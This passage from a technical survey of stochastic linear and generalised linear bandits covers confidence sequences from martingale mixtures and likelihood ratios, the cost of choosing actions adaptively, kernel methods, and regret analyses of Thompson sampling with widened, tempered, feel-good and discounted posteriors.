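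Finding the optimistic action requires maximising jointly over actions and parameters, which is NP-hard for general action sets. If the action set is fixed, the learner can do this less often by playing the same action until $\det V_t$ has doubled, which multiplies the regret bound by about $\sqrt2$. In the two-feature example, it would then change its action at most 24 times in 10,000 rounds.

### Mixtures that adapt to past data

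The normal distribution over $u$ stays the same in every round. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, let the mixing distribution change as data arrive. They average over forecasts of the expected rewards instead of directions. If $f_s$ is a forecast made before $X_s$ arrives, the sub-Gaussian condition implies that

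$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^t\bigl[(X_s-\phi_s^\top\theta^*)^2-(X_s-f_s)^2\bigr]\Bigr)$$

is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the squared errors of the true parameter then sum to at most the squared errors of the forecasts plus $2\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)$, in all rounds. Good forecasts leave few parameters that fit the data well enough.

A learner that is unsure of its forecasts can average over many of them. Let $P_t$ be a distribution over the first $t$ forecasts. The average remains a supermartingale if $P_t$ depends only on what the learner knows before $X_t$ arrives and gives the first $t-1$ forecasts the same distribution as $P_{t-1}$. The learner may use all past data to make its next forecast, but it may not revise old forecasts after seeing their rewards. This restriction avoids the error in Chugg and colleagues' theorem on changing priors, which reweighted old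 evidence after it had been observed.

If $P_t$ is normal with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance matrix $C_t$, the integral has a closed form. Writing $X_{1:t}$ for the vector of rewards, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in all rounds,

$$\sum_{s=1}^t(X_s-\phi_s^\top\theta^*)^2\le\|X_{1:t}-\mu_t\|^2_{(I+C_t/\sigma^2)^{-1}}+\sigma^2\log\det\Bigl(I+\frac{C_t}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)+2\sigma^2\log\frac1\delta.$$

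A larger $C_t$ reduces the effect of forecast errors but increases the determinant. The inequality and the condition $\|\theta^*\|\le B$ together confine $\theta^*$ to the intersection of an ellipsoid and a ball. Flynn and colleagues propose two optimistic algorithms. CMM-UCB computes the upper limits over this intersection numerically, and AMM-UCB uses a slightly looser formula that takes less computation.

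Their standard choice of $P_t$ does not use past rewards at all. It draws $\theta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $cI$ and forecasts $\phi_s^\top\theta$ in every round. With $\alpha=\sigma^2/c$, AMM-UCB then uses the same centre and shape as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' ellipsoid, but the radius

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2\Bigl(2\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac{\det V_t}{\alpha^d}\Bigr)+\alpha B^2}.$$

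The earlier radius is the sum of the square roots of these two terms, which is always larger than the new radius, by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. In the three-action example, the new radius is 2.11 instead of 2.86, which lowers the third action's upper limit from 1.11 to 0.98.

Flynn and colleagues tested the algorithms by having them choose the settings of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, for three datasets. An action was a combination of settings, and the reward was the classifier's accuracy on validation data. The features came from a neural network layer with 20 outputs and random weights. The table shows the test accuracy of the chosen settings, averaged over 500 rounds and 100 repetitions, and the best accuracy found on the first dataset.

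| Algorithm | Raisin | Maternal | Banknotes | Raisin, best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMM-UCB | 0.818 | 0.744 | 0.954 | 0.893 |
| AMM-UCB | 0.800 | 0.736 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| Optimism with the 2011 ellipsoid | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.929 | 0.891 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.926 | 0.891 |
| Thompson sampling, widened posterior | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.808 | 0.884 |

Methods with tighter sets spent fewer rounds on poor settings, but all the methods eventually found settings of nearly the same quality. Accuracy is only approximately linear in random features, so the regret guarantee does not strictly apply to these tasks.

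All these runs used the standard distribution, so the gain over the 2011 ellipsoid does not come from adapting to data. Flynn and colleagues separately tested an adaptive version in ten runs on the Raisin task, basing each new forecast on the mean and variance of a Gaussian process fitted to the earlier rounds. Accuracy rose slightly, and the radius levelled off instead of growing logarithmically. A proof that the radius stays of order $\sqrt d$ would improve the regret bound to order $d\sqrt{T\log T}$, but so far the only evidence is this experiment.

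In another test, Flynn and colleagues centred the mixing distribution on $-\theta^*$, the negative of the true parameter. The confidence limits became wider but still contained the true function, whereas a Bayesian credible interval with the corresponding prior did not contain it. With a suitable prior, the Bayesian interval was slightly narrower than the confidence limits.

### Rewards that are not linear

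A linear function is a poor model for the probability of a click, because it can go below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression instead sets this probability to $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with $z=\phi_t^\top\theta^*$. It is a generalised linear model, in which the reward $x$ has a density of the form $e^{zx-\psi(z)}h(x)$ and mean $\psi'(z)$. The family also includes linear models with normal noise and Poisson models for counts.

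For such models, the likelihood ratio is a natural supermartingale. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the negative log-likelihood of the first $t$ rewards under $\theta$. For fixed $\theta$, the process $\exp(\ell_t(\theta^*)-\ell_t(\theta))$ is a martingale, since

$$\int p_{\theta^*}(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)}\,dx=\int p_\theta(x)\,dx=1$$

in every round, whichever action the learner chose.

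Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, obtain a confidence sequence from this martingale with a uniform prior. Let the prior be uniform over the ball of radius $B$, and let $\hat\theta_t$ be the parameter in the ball with the highest likelihood. For the posterior, shrink the ball towards $\hat\theta_t$ by a factor $c\le1$ and take the uniform distribution on the smaller ball. Its volume is $c^d$ times the original volume, so the KL divergence is $d\log(1/c)$. Every point in it lies within $2Bc$ of $\hat\theta_t$. In logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, $\ell_t$ changes by at most $t$ per unit of distance. The master theorem therefore gives

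$$\ell_t(\theta^*)-\ell_t(\hat\theta_t)\le\log\frac1\delta+d\log\frac1c+2Bct.$$

Setting $c=d/(2Bt)$, which is allowed once $2Bt\ge d$, turns the right-hand side into

$$\log\frac1\delta+d\log\frac{2eBt}{d}.$$

The confidence set consists of all parameters in the ball whose log-likelihood is within this distance of the maximum. The set is convex because $\ell_t$ is. For two features, 10,000 rounds, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=5$, the distance is about 26.6. Increasing $B$ to 50 adds only 4.6.

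Lee and colleagues say their confidence sequence for 0-or-1 rewards is the first whose radius does not grow polynomially with $B$. The regret bounds for their optimistic algorithm, OFUGLB, also avoid this growth in logistic bandits and other models with bounded rewards. In numerical experiments on logistic bandits, OFUGLB performed at least as well as earlier algorithms.

### Confidence sets from forecasting

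The likelihood ratio remains a martingale if a forecaster replaces the fixed $\theta$. Suppose that before each reward arrives, some algorithm announces a density $p_s$ for it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in all rounds,

$$\ell_t(\theta^*)\le\sum_{s=1}^t-\log p_s(X_s)+\log\frac1\delta.$$

With high probability, the true parameter's logarithmic loss is at most a given forecaster's loss plus $\log(1/\delta)$. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) subtracts $\ell_t(\hat\theta_t)$, the loss of the best fixed parameter in hindsight, from both sides of this inequality. The right side becomes $\log(1/\delta)$ plus the forecaster's regret, which is its extra loss compared with that best fixed parameter. A bound on this regret therefore bounds the width of the confidence set.

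The proof only requires that a forecaster with low regret exists. The learner never has to run it, so it can be impractical to compute. Regret bounds in online learning usually hold for every possible sequence of data, so the proof needs probability only for Ville's inequality. The uniform-prior argument is an example in which the forecaster averages the predictions of all parameters in the ball, and its regret is at most the KL divergence plus the loss from spreading the posterior.

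In the linear model, a forecaster that predicts a single value and is scored by squared error gives a confidence set with width of order $d\log^2t$, while forecasters that predict a whole distribution achieve order $d\log t$.

Clerico and colleagues also describe a second construction, which does run the forecaster and centres the set on its predictions. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameter that the forecaster announces before round $s$. In the linear model with normal noise of variance 1, the set consists of the $\theta$ that satisfy

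$$\sum_{s=1}^t\bigl(\phi_s^\top(\theta_s-\theta)\bigr)^2\le4\,\mathrm{Reg}_t(\theta)+8\log\frac1\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_t(\theta)$ bounds the forecaster's regret against $\theta$. (Their general theorem has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof makes the intended direction clear.) This version needs low regret only against the true parameter, which helps if that parameter has a simple structure. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 weights are nonzero. For forecasters that average over sparse parameters, the leading terms of the regret bound after 10,000 rounds are then about $5\log10{,}000+5\log(2e\cdot200)\approx81$, while $d\log t$ is about 9,200.

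If the learner fixes its actions in advance, the hypothetical forecaster can use the whole list of feature vectors from the start. This lowers its regret and tightens the confidence sets.

### The price of choosing actions adaptively

For actions chosen without looking at the rewards, the error $\phi(a)^\top(\hat\theta_t-\theta^*)$ for one fixed action is a sum of noise terms with fixed weights, plus the regularisation error. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is at most

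$$\Bigl(\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta}+\sqrt\alpha\,B\Bigr)\|\phi(a)\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

which contains no determinant and hence no factor $\sqrt d$. With 20 features, 10,000 rounds and the constants used above, the noise part of the factor is 1.36, compared with up to 5.71 for the ellipsoid. Even after a union bound over 1,000 actions and all 10,000 rounds, it is only 3.15.

The gap is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose there are 100 sites, each with an unknown baseline reward, and a dial whose effect on the reward is unknown but the same at every site. Suppose also that all 101 of these parameters are zero. The learner visits each site twice. On the first visit, it leaves the dial at 0. On the second, it sets the dial to −1 if the first reward was positive and to +1 if it was negative.

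A site whose first reward was high by luck tends to give a lower reward the second time, when the dial is down, and a site with an unlucky first reward tends to give a higher one when the dial is up. Least squares attributes these changes to the dial, so every site biases the estimated effect in the same direction. With standard normal noise, the estimate is about 0.80, although the true effect is zero. The usual standard error is 0.14, so the estimate is off by 5.6 standard errors. If the learner had set the dial by coin flips, an error of even two standard errors would have been unusual. With $m$ sites the error is about $0.56\sqrt m$ standard errors, so it grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

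This example concerns intervals around the least-squares estimate, but Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues prove a lower bound for every estimator (*Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, 2021). They draw $\theta^*$ from a prior, compute its posterior, and show that no estimator can have a small average error under an adaptive rule. Hu and Simchi-Levi report that the resulting rate in finite dimensions is $\sqrt{d\log n}$ after $n$ observations, which matches the ellipsoid's rate (*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, 2026). Tor Lattimore proved a corresponding result for a continuous-time version of the problem in 2023.

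These limits apply to confidence sets that must be valid for every way of choosing actions. A particular algorithm may choose its actions less adversarially than the worst-case learner, so its regret may be lower than the bound proved with the confidence ellipsoid.

### Kernels and infinitely many features

Kernel methods extend the linear model to functions with infinitely many features. A kernel $k(a,a')$ gives the inner product of two feature vectors, so the learner never has to compute the vectors themselves. The proof that the ellipsoid is a valid confidence set still works, but a bound in terms of $d$ would be infinite. Analysts instead use the information gain $\gamma_n$, the largest possible log-determinant after $n$ observations. With $d$ features it is of order $d\log n$, but for kernels that allow rough functions it can grow as a power of $n$.

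GP-UCB, which acts optimistically using these confidence sets, has a standard regret bound of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. If $\gamma_T$ grows like $\sqrt T$, this bound is linear in $T$, so it does not show that the algorithm learns. Other algorithms achieve $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ in this case, by collecting data in stages. The actions in each stage do not depend on the noise in that stage, so the narrower intervals for fixed designs apply. In 2021 Sattar Vakili, Jonathan Scarlett and Tara Javidi asked whether the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ in the adaptive intervals could be reduced to a power of $\log n$, which would have closed the gap for GP-UCB as well.

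Hu and Simchi-Levi showed in November 2026 that it cannot in general. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in one coordinate and a kernel for periodic functions in another. The learner visits equally spaced points on the circle 20 times and shifts the linear coordinate against its past errors, much as with the dial. For large $n$, with probability at least 6/11, the error at a point fixed in advance is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ posterior standard deviations. At the roughness where $\gamma_n$ grows like $\sqrt n$, the necessary width in posterior standard deviations about triples when there is a hundred times as much data.

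It is still open whether the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, the usual choices in practice, have this problem on their own. The result also does not settle how large the regret of GP-UCB with fixed regularisation is, since the points the algorithm selects may never form such a design.

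## Thompson sampling and other learners that act on their posterior

Thompson sampling, which dates back to Thompson's 1933 article, replaces the optimistic learner's computationally demanding search over actions and parameters with a random draw. In each round, the learner draws a parameter $\tilde\theta_t$ from its posterior and plays the action that would be best if $\tilde\theta_t$ were the true parameter. It therefore plays each action with the posterior probability that it is best.

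In the linear model of the previous section, let the prior be normal with mean zero and covariance $(\sigma^2/\alpha)I$, and treat the noise as normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule adds the exponents of the prior and the likelihood, and completing the square gives the posterior $\mathcal N(\hat\theta_t,\sigma^2V_t^{-1})$, with the same regularised least-squares estimate and the same matrix as before. Each observation updates them by

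$$V_t=V_{t-1}+\phi_t\phi_t^\top,\qquad\hat\theta_t=\hat\theta_{t-1}+V_t^{-1}\phi_t\bigl(X_t-\phi_t^\top\hat\theta_{t-1}\bigr).$$

In the example with three actions, the two weights have posterior means 0.5 and 0.4 and standard deviations 0.05 and 0.1. Thompson sampling plays the third action with probability 93% and the first with probability 7%. It almost never plays the second action, which is best only if the second weight is more than three times the first.

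### Credibility, coverage and PAC-Bayes

Let $C_t$ be a set that contains 95% of the posterior probability after round $t$. There are three kinds of guarantee one might want for $C_t$.

- Credibility means $\mathbb P(\theta^*\in C_t\mid\mathcal F_t)=0.95$. It treats $\theta^*$ as a random draw from the prior and assumes that the noise model is right.
- Coverage means that for every fixed $\theta^*$, the probability that $C_t$ contains $\theta^*$ in all rounds is at least 95%.
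- A PAC-Bayes guarantee also takes $\theta^*$ as fixed, but it bounds an average over hypotheses, for every posterior at once. It does not say that $\theta^*$ lies in a set to which the posterior gives high probability.

Bayes' rule takes no notice of how the learner chose its actions. If $q_s(A_s)$ is the probability of choosing $A_s$ given the history, the posterior is

$$\rho_t(\theta)\propto\nu(\theta)\prod_{s=1}^tq_s(A_s)\,p_\theta(X_s\mid A_s)\propto\nu(\theta)\prod_{s=1}^tp_\theta(X_s\mid A_s),$$

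because $q_s(A_s)$ is the same for every $\theta$. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, point out this cancellation. Credibility therefore survives adaptive data collection, but coverage need not.

Suppose an arm has standard normal noise and its mean $\mu$ has a standard normal prior. After $n$ pulls, the 95% credible interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n+1}$ either side of the posterior mean. A learner pulls the arm until this interval excludes zero. If $\mu=0$, the learner stops with probability 1 and the interval is then wrong, just as with an ordinary confidence interval. If $\mu$ is drawn from the prior, the interval contains $\mu$ with probability exactly 95% when the learner stops. These two results are consistent because the prior gives probability zero to $\mu=0$ and little to values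 very close to it. Whatever $\mu$ is, some later interval will miss it, so neither result guarantees coverage over all rounds together.

The dial experiment of the previous section shows the same effect after a fixed number of rounds. With a very wide prior, the credible interval for the dial's effect is almost the same as the usual least-squares interval, which was far from the true effect of zero. But such a prior puts most sites' baselines far from zero, where the sign of the first reward depends almost entirely on the baseline and hardly on the noise, so the learner's rule does little harm. The interval's credibility is an average over these mostly harmless cases, whereas the baselines in the experiment were all zero.

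A Bayesian learner can still extract a valid confidence sequence from its posterior. For fixed $\theta^*$, the ratio

$$M_t=\frac{\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\nu}\bigl[\prod_{s\le t}p_\theta(X_s\mid A_s)\bigr]}{\prod_{s\le t}p_{\theta^*}(X_s\mid A_s)}$$

is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, since it averages the likelihood ratios of the previous section over the prior. Bayes' rule gives $\rho_t(\theta^*)=\nu(\theta^*)/M_t$. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior density at the truth stays above $\delta$ times the prior density in all rounds. The parameters that meet this condition form a confidence sequence. This is the master theorem applied to the Bayesian posterior, for which the change-of-measure formula holds with equality. In the one-arm example with a mean near zero, the half-width is 0.33 after 100 pulls and 0.039 after 10,000, compared with 0.20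 and 0.020 for the credible interval.

*Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) gives conditions under which, as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution and the credible interval approaches the textbook interval around the sample mean. Under adaptive sampling, the textbook interval can fail to have its nominal coverage even in the limit, so collecting more data does not guarantee that the credible interval will have correct coverage.

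### A regret proof that needs a wider posterior

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved the first substantial regret bound for Thompson sampling with contexts. They use the normal posterior only as a device for choosing actions, so neither the prior nor the noise model has to be correct. The noise need only be sub-Gaussian, and an adversary may pick the available actions after seeing the history. Let $\alpha=1$, and let $\theta^*$ and the feature vectors have length at most 1. The learner draws

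$$\tilde\theta_t\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\hat\theta_{t-1},v_t^2V_{t-1}^{-1}\bigr),\qquad v_t=\sigma\sqrt{9d\ln(t/\delta)}.$$

The posterior itself would have $\sigma$ in place of $v_t$, so this widens its standard deviation by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\ln t}$.

The first step shows that the centre of the distribution is close to the truth. Write $s_t(a)=\|\phi(a)\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. With high probability, the confidence ellipsoid gives, for all actions,

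$$\bigl|\phi(a)^\top(\hat\theta_{t-1}-\theta^*)\bigr|\le\ell_ts_t(a),\qquad\ell_t=\sigma\sqrt{d\ln(t^3/\delta)}+1.$$

Agrawal and Goyal allow a failure probability of $\delta/t^2$ in round $t$ and state that the total is at most $\delta/2$, but these probabilities sum to about $1.6\,\delta$. The self-normalised bound holds in all rounds at once, so applying it once with failure probability $\delta/2$ fixes the error and changes the constants slightly.

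The second step gives a lower bound on the probability of optimism, meaning that the sampled reward of the best action $a^*$ exceeds its true reward. The sampled reward is normal, with a mean at most $\ell_ts_t(a^*)$ below the true reward and a standard deviation of $v_ts_t(a^*)$. Unless the noise is very small, $v_t\ge\ell_t$, so the probability is at least 0.16. The proof uses the smaller constant $p=1/(4e\sqrt\pi)\approx0.052$. Without widening, the lower bound can be close to zero. With 20 features, 10,000 rounds and $\sigma=1/2$, the edge of the ellipsoid can be 13.4 posterior standard deviations from its centre, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by that much with a probability of order $10^{-41}$.

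The third step rules out actions that the learner already knows well. With probability at least $1-1/t^2$, all sampled rewards lie within $g_ts_t(a)$ of the true ones, where

$$g_t=\sqrt{4d\ln t}\;v_t+\ell_t.$$

An action is saturated if its expected reward is more than $g_ts_t(a)$ below that of the best action. The sampled reward of a saturated action stays below the best action's expected reward. The learner therefore plays an unsaturated action whenever the best action's sampled reward exceeds its expected reward. The probability of playing an unsaturated action is at least $p-1/t^2$.

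It remains to compare the loss with what the learner gains in information. Let $\bar a$ be the unsaturated action with the smallest $s_t$. The learner played $A_t$ because its sampled reward was at least that of $\bar a$, so the loss is at most

$$2g_ts_t(\bar a)+g_ts_t(A_t).$$

Since the learner plays an unsaturated action with probability about $p$ or more, $s_t(\bar a)$ is at most about $1/p$ times the expected value of $s_t(A_t)$. Hence

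$$\mathbb E[\text{loss in round }t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le\frac{3g_t}{p}\,\mathbb E[s_t(A_t)\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]+\frac{2g_t}{pt^2}.$$

The total loss minus the sum of these terms, with $s_t(A_t)$ in place of its expectation, is a supermartingale, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds supermartingales with bounded steps, shows that this difference is unlikely to grow large. The determinant argument of the previous section bounds $\sum_ts_t(A_t)$ by a multiple of $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$. Because $g_T$ is of order $d\ln T$, the regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T(\ln T)^{3/2}$. Agrawal and Goyal state $\ln T$ instead of $(\ln T)^{3/2}$, but their last step drops a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ from $g_T$.

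Optimism achieves a regret of $d\sqrt T\ln T$. The additional factor of $\sqrt{d\ln T}$ comes from the widening. Using $\sigma$ instead of $v_t$ would reduce $g_t$ to order $\sqrt{d\ln t}$, but the second step would then fail. With only $N$ actions, a union bound over them gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T\ln N}$, up to logarithms of $T$.

The constants are very large. With two features, infinitely many actions, $\sigma=1/2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the printed formulas give over ten million after 10,000 rounds, compared with about 3,400 for optimism. Widening also makes the learner explore far more. In the three-action example, it multiplies the standard deviations by about 12 and cuts the probability of playing the third action from 93% to 28%.

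### When Thompson sampling fails without widening

If $\theta^*$ is a draw from the learner's own prior and the noise model is correct, no widening is necessary. Given the history, $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ then have the same distribution, so

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_a\phi(a)^\top\tilde\theta_t\Bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_a\phi(a)^\top\theta^*\Bigr].$$

On average, the best achievable reward under the sampled parameter equals the best achievable reward under the true one, so the expected loss reduces to an estimation error at the action played. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy used this idea in 2014 to bound the regret, averaged over the prior, by order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves that a wide prior still adds to this average regret, because every policy generally has a burn-in term that depends on the prior's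 covariance.

For a fixed truth the result can be very different. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, construct problems in which the unwidened learner has linear regret for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $d$. Here is a simplified version of one of them. There are 300 weights, all equal to 1, but the learner's prior gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The learner has three actions:

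- a null action with feature vector zero, which earns 0 on average;
- a bad action that earns $-0.1$ times the sum of the first 100 weights, or $-10$;
- a good action that earns the same $-10$ plus 0.1 times the sum of the other 200 weights, or $+10$.

With probability 1/4, the learner's first draw makes it play the bad action. The reward of about $-10$ moves its estimate for that action to $-5$. The good action depends on the same 100 weights, so its estimate also falls to $-5$, with a standard deviation of 1.58. From then on, the good action's sampled reward is positive with probability about 0.0008 per round. Otherwise the learner almost always plays the null action, whose reward contains no information about the weights, so the posterior stays the same. The learner takes about 1,300 rounds on average to play the good action, and loses 10 in each round until then. With 1,200 weights, the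 average wait would be about eight billion rounds.

Another construction works even if the prior is correct and the rewards contain less noise than the learner assumes. For each of many pairs of weights, the learner observes both once and then chooses one to observe again. Even if the rewards have no noise, the learner assumes noise with variance 1, which pulls its estimates towards zero. The second observation moves the estimate of the chosen weight from half its true value to two thirds. The learner tends to choose positive weights, so the sum of the estimates in each pair is too high by 0.054 on average. Hamidi and Bayati then offer the learner a choice between the null action and one that combines these small errors to its disadvantage.

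This matters only when the number of weights is large. Suppose the second action's true reward is $\sqrt2$, one prior standard deviation above zero. The learner plays that action about once in four million rounds with 10,000 pairs, but with 1,000 pairs the probability is 16% per round, so the learner soon tries it. The construction settles the worst-case question, but it is weak evidence about problems with a few dozen features.

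Both examples rely on a trap, an action that loses reward and provides no information. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove that without such traps Thompson sampling can match optimism when the action set is smooth and strongly convex. On the unit ball, for example, the best action for $\tilde\theta_t$ points in the direction of $\tilde\theta_t$, so each random draw leads to a slightly different action and provides information about new directions. An angle of $\varepsilon$ between $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ adds only about $\|\theta^*\|\varepsilon^2/2$ to the regret in that round. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of the unwidened learner is of order $d\sqrt T\log T$ for all $T$ simultaneously. The proof uses the information from every draw, whereas earlier proofs used only the optimistic draws.

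Hamidi and Bayati also show that less widening is enough if the best action varies enough between rounds and the posterior is not much wider in one direction than in the others. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 random actions per round, they widened the posterior fully only when its width became too uneven across directions, and otherwise by a factor of 5. The regret was much closer to that of a learner with no widening than to that of one that always widened fully.

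### Tempered posteriors

Another way to widen a posterior is to temper it by raising the likelihood to a power $\kappa<1$. In the Gaussian model this multiplies the information from each observation by $\kappa$, so with $\kappa=1/d$ and plenty of data the standard deviations are $\sqrt d$ times as large. Jaiswal and colleagues use tempering to extend the regret analysis to priors and rewards that are not normal. They replace Agrawal and Goyal's use of the formula for normal tails with a proof that the tempered posterior is close enough to normal for optimistic draws to remain likely.

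Their bound grows exponentially with $d$ for fixed $\kappa$, but choosing $\kappa$ proportional to $1/d$ gives $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\log T$. They also prove a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for that choice, so a sharper proof cannot remove the extra $\sqrt d$ in the worst case with this much widening. Together with Hamidi and Bayati's examples, this makes it unlikely that a fixed amount of widening could attain the best rate on every linear problem. Ordinary bandits are easier, and *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) shows that tempered posteriors work there for any $\kappa$ between 0 and 1.

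Widening also helps analysts who want to estimate the arms' means afterwards. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) considers two equally good arms with normal rewards. Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the sample means are not asymptotically normal and textbook confidence intervals cover the true means too rarely. Multiplying the posterior variance by a logarithmic factor restores the coverage and raises the regret by only a logarithmic factor. According to *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026), if the variance is multiplied by $m\ge4$, an arm that is worse by $\Delta$ receives, for large $T$, at most

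$$1+\frac{Cm}{\Delta^2}\Bigl(1+\log\Bigl(1+\frac{T\Delta^2}{m}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

pulls on average over $T$ rounds, for some constant $C$. These intervals are valid at one large sample size and do not form confidence sequences.

### Feel-Good Thompson Sampling

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shifts the posterior towards hypotheses that predict high rewards, whereas widening the posterior adds randomness in every direction.

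His motivating example has two actions and $N$ hypotheses with equal prior weight. The first action has reward 0.5 under every hypothesis. The second has reward 1 under the true hypothesis and at most 0.4 under all others. The learner tries the second action only if it draws the true hypothesis, which has probability $1/N$. Until then it learns nothing, because all hypotheses predict the same reward for the first action. The regret after $T$ rounds is at least $0.5\,T(1-1/N)^T$, which is 184 for $N=T=1{,}000$. If the true hypothesis were drawn from the prior, this case would arise in only one problem out of a thousand.

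Let $f_\theta(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ under $\theta$, and let $\mathcal A_s$ be the actions available in round $s$. Zhang's posterior is

$$\rho_t(\theta)\propto\nu(\theta)\exp\Bigl(-\eta\sum_{s=1}^t\bigl(f_\theta(A_s)-X_s\bigr)^2+c\sum_{s=1}^t\min\Bigl\{1,\max_{a\in\mathcal A_s}f_\theta(a)\Bigr\}\Bigr).$$

The first sum measures fit, and the second is the "feel-good" bonus. In the example, the bonus multiplies the true hypothesis's weight relative to the others by $e^{c/2}$ each round. With a million hypotheses and $c=0.01$, the learner takes about 1,600 rounds on average to first draw the true one, compared with a million without the bonus.

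For the regret bound, let $f^*(a)$ be the true expected reward and split the loss in round $t$ into

$$\bigl[f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A_t)-f^*(A_t)\bigr]+\Bigl[\max_{a\in\mathcal A_t}f^*(a)-f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A_t)\Bigr].$$

The second bracket is positive when the drawn hypothesis is too pessimistic. It averages to zero if the truth comes from the prior, and otherwise the bonus controls it. The first bracket is the prediction error at the action that $\tilde\theta_t$ itself selected. Such errors tend to be large, because a hypothesis selects actions that it overrates. Zhang compares them with the errors of a second hypothesis $\theta'$, drawn independently from the same posterior. For every $m>0$,

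$$\mathbb E\bigl[f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A_t)-f^*(A_t)\bigr]\le m\,\mathbb E\bigl[(f_{\theta'}(A_t)-f^*(A_t))^2\bigr]+\frac{D}{4m}.$$

The decoupling coefficient $D$ is at most $K$ for $K$ actions and at most $d$ in the linear model. Zhang bounds the remaining quantity, the squared prediction errors, using the logarithm of an exponential average under the prior. By the change-of-measure formula, this contributes $\ln N$ to the bound for $N$ equally weighted hypotheses and about $d\ln T$ for $d$ parameters.

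In the linear model, the expected regret is of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$, without the extra $\sqrt d$. The learner must know the horizon $T$, since $c$ should be of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The bonus also makes the posterior non-normal, so the learner has to sample from it approximately with Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) compares several such methods. Zhang's version did best in linear bandits and a smoothed variant did best in logistic ones, but when the learners used neural networks on six real datasets, both tended to do worse than ordinary Thompson sampling.

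### Posteriors that forget old data

If the reward parameter changes over time, a posterior that weights all data equally becomes confident about an outdated average. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Sequential Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Linear Contextual Bandits*, temper each observation according to its age:

$$\rho_t(\theta)\propto\nu(\theta)\prod_{s=1}^tp_\theta(X_s\mid A_s)^{\gamma^{t-s}},\qquad0<\gamma<1.$$

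With a normal prior $\mathcal N(m_0,\Sigma_0)$, the posterior is normal with a mean $m_t$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ given by

$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^t\gamma^{t-s}\phi_s\phi_s^\top.$$

Let $\theta^*_t$ be the true parameter in round $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all actions and all rounds up to a horizon $T$,

$$\bigl|\phi(a)^\top(m_{t-1}-\theta^*_t)\bigr|\le\bigl(D_{t-1}+E_{t-1}+\Pi_{t-1}\bigr)\|\phi(a)\|_{\Sigma_{t-1}}.$$

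For feature vectors of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most $B$, the terms for drift, noise and the prior are

$$\begin{aligned}D_t&=\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^t\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^k\gamma^{t-s}}\;\|\theta^*_k-\theta^*_{k+1}\|,\\E_t&=\sqrt{2\log\frac T\delta+d\log\Bigl(1+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)}{d\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^t\gamma^{2(t-s)}\Bigr)},\\\Pi_t&=\max_{\|\theta\|\le B}\|\Sigma_0^{-1}(m_0-\theta)\|_{\Sigma_t}.\end{aligned}$$

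The printed drift term lacks the factor $1/\sigma$, which the last steps of its proof lose.

The noise term contains $\log T$ because the proof takes a union bound over the $T$ rounds. The union bound is needed because the weights of old observations change in every round, so the weighted noise sum is not a martingale over time. For a fixed $t$ the weights are constants, and Ville's inequality gives a self-normalised bound. The lemma holds for the learner's whole sequence of weighted posteriors but, unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, not for arbitrary posteriors.

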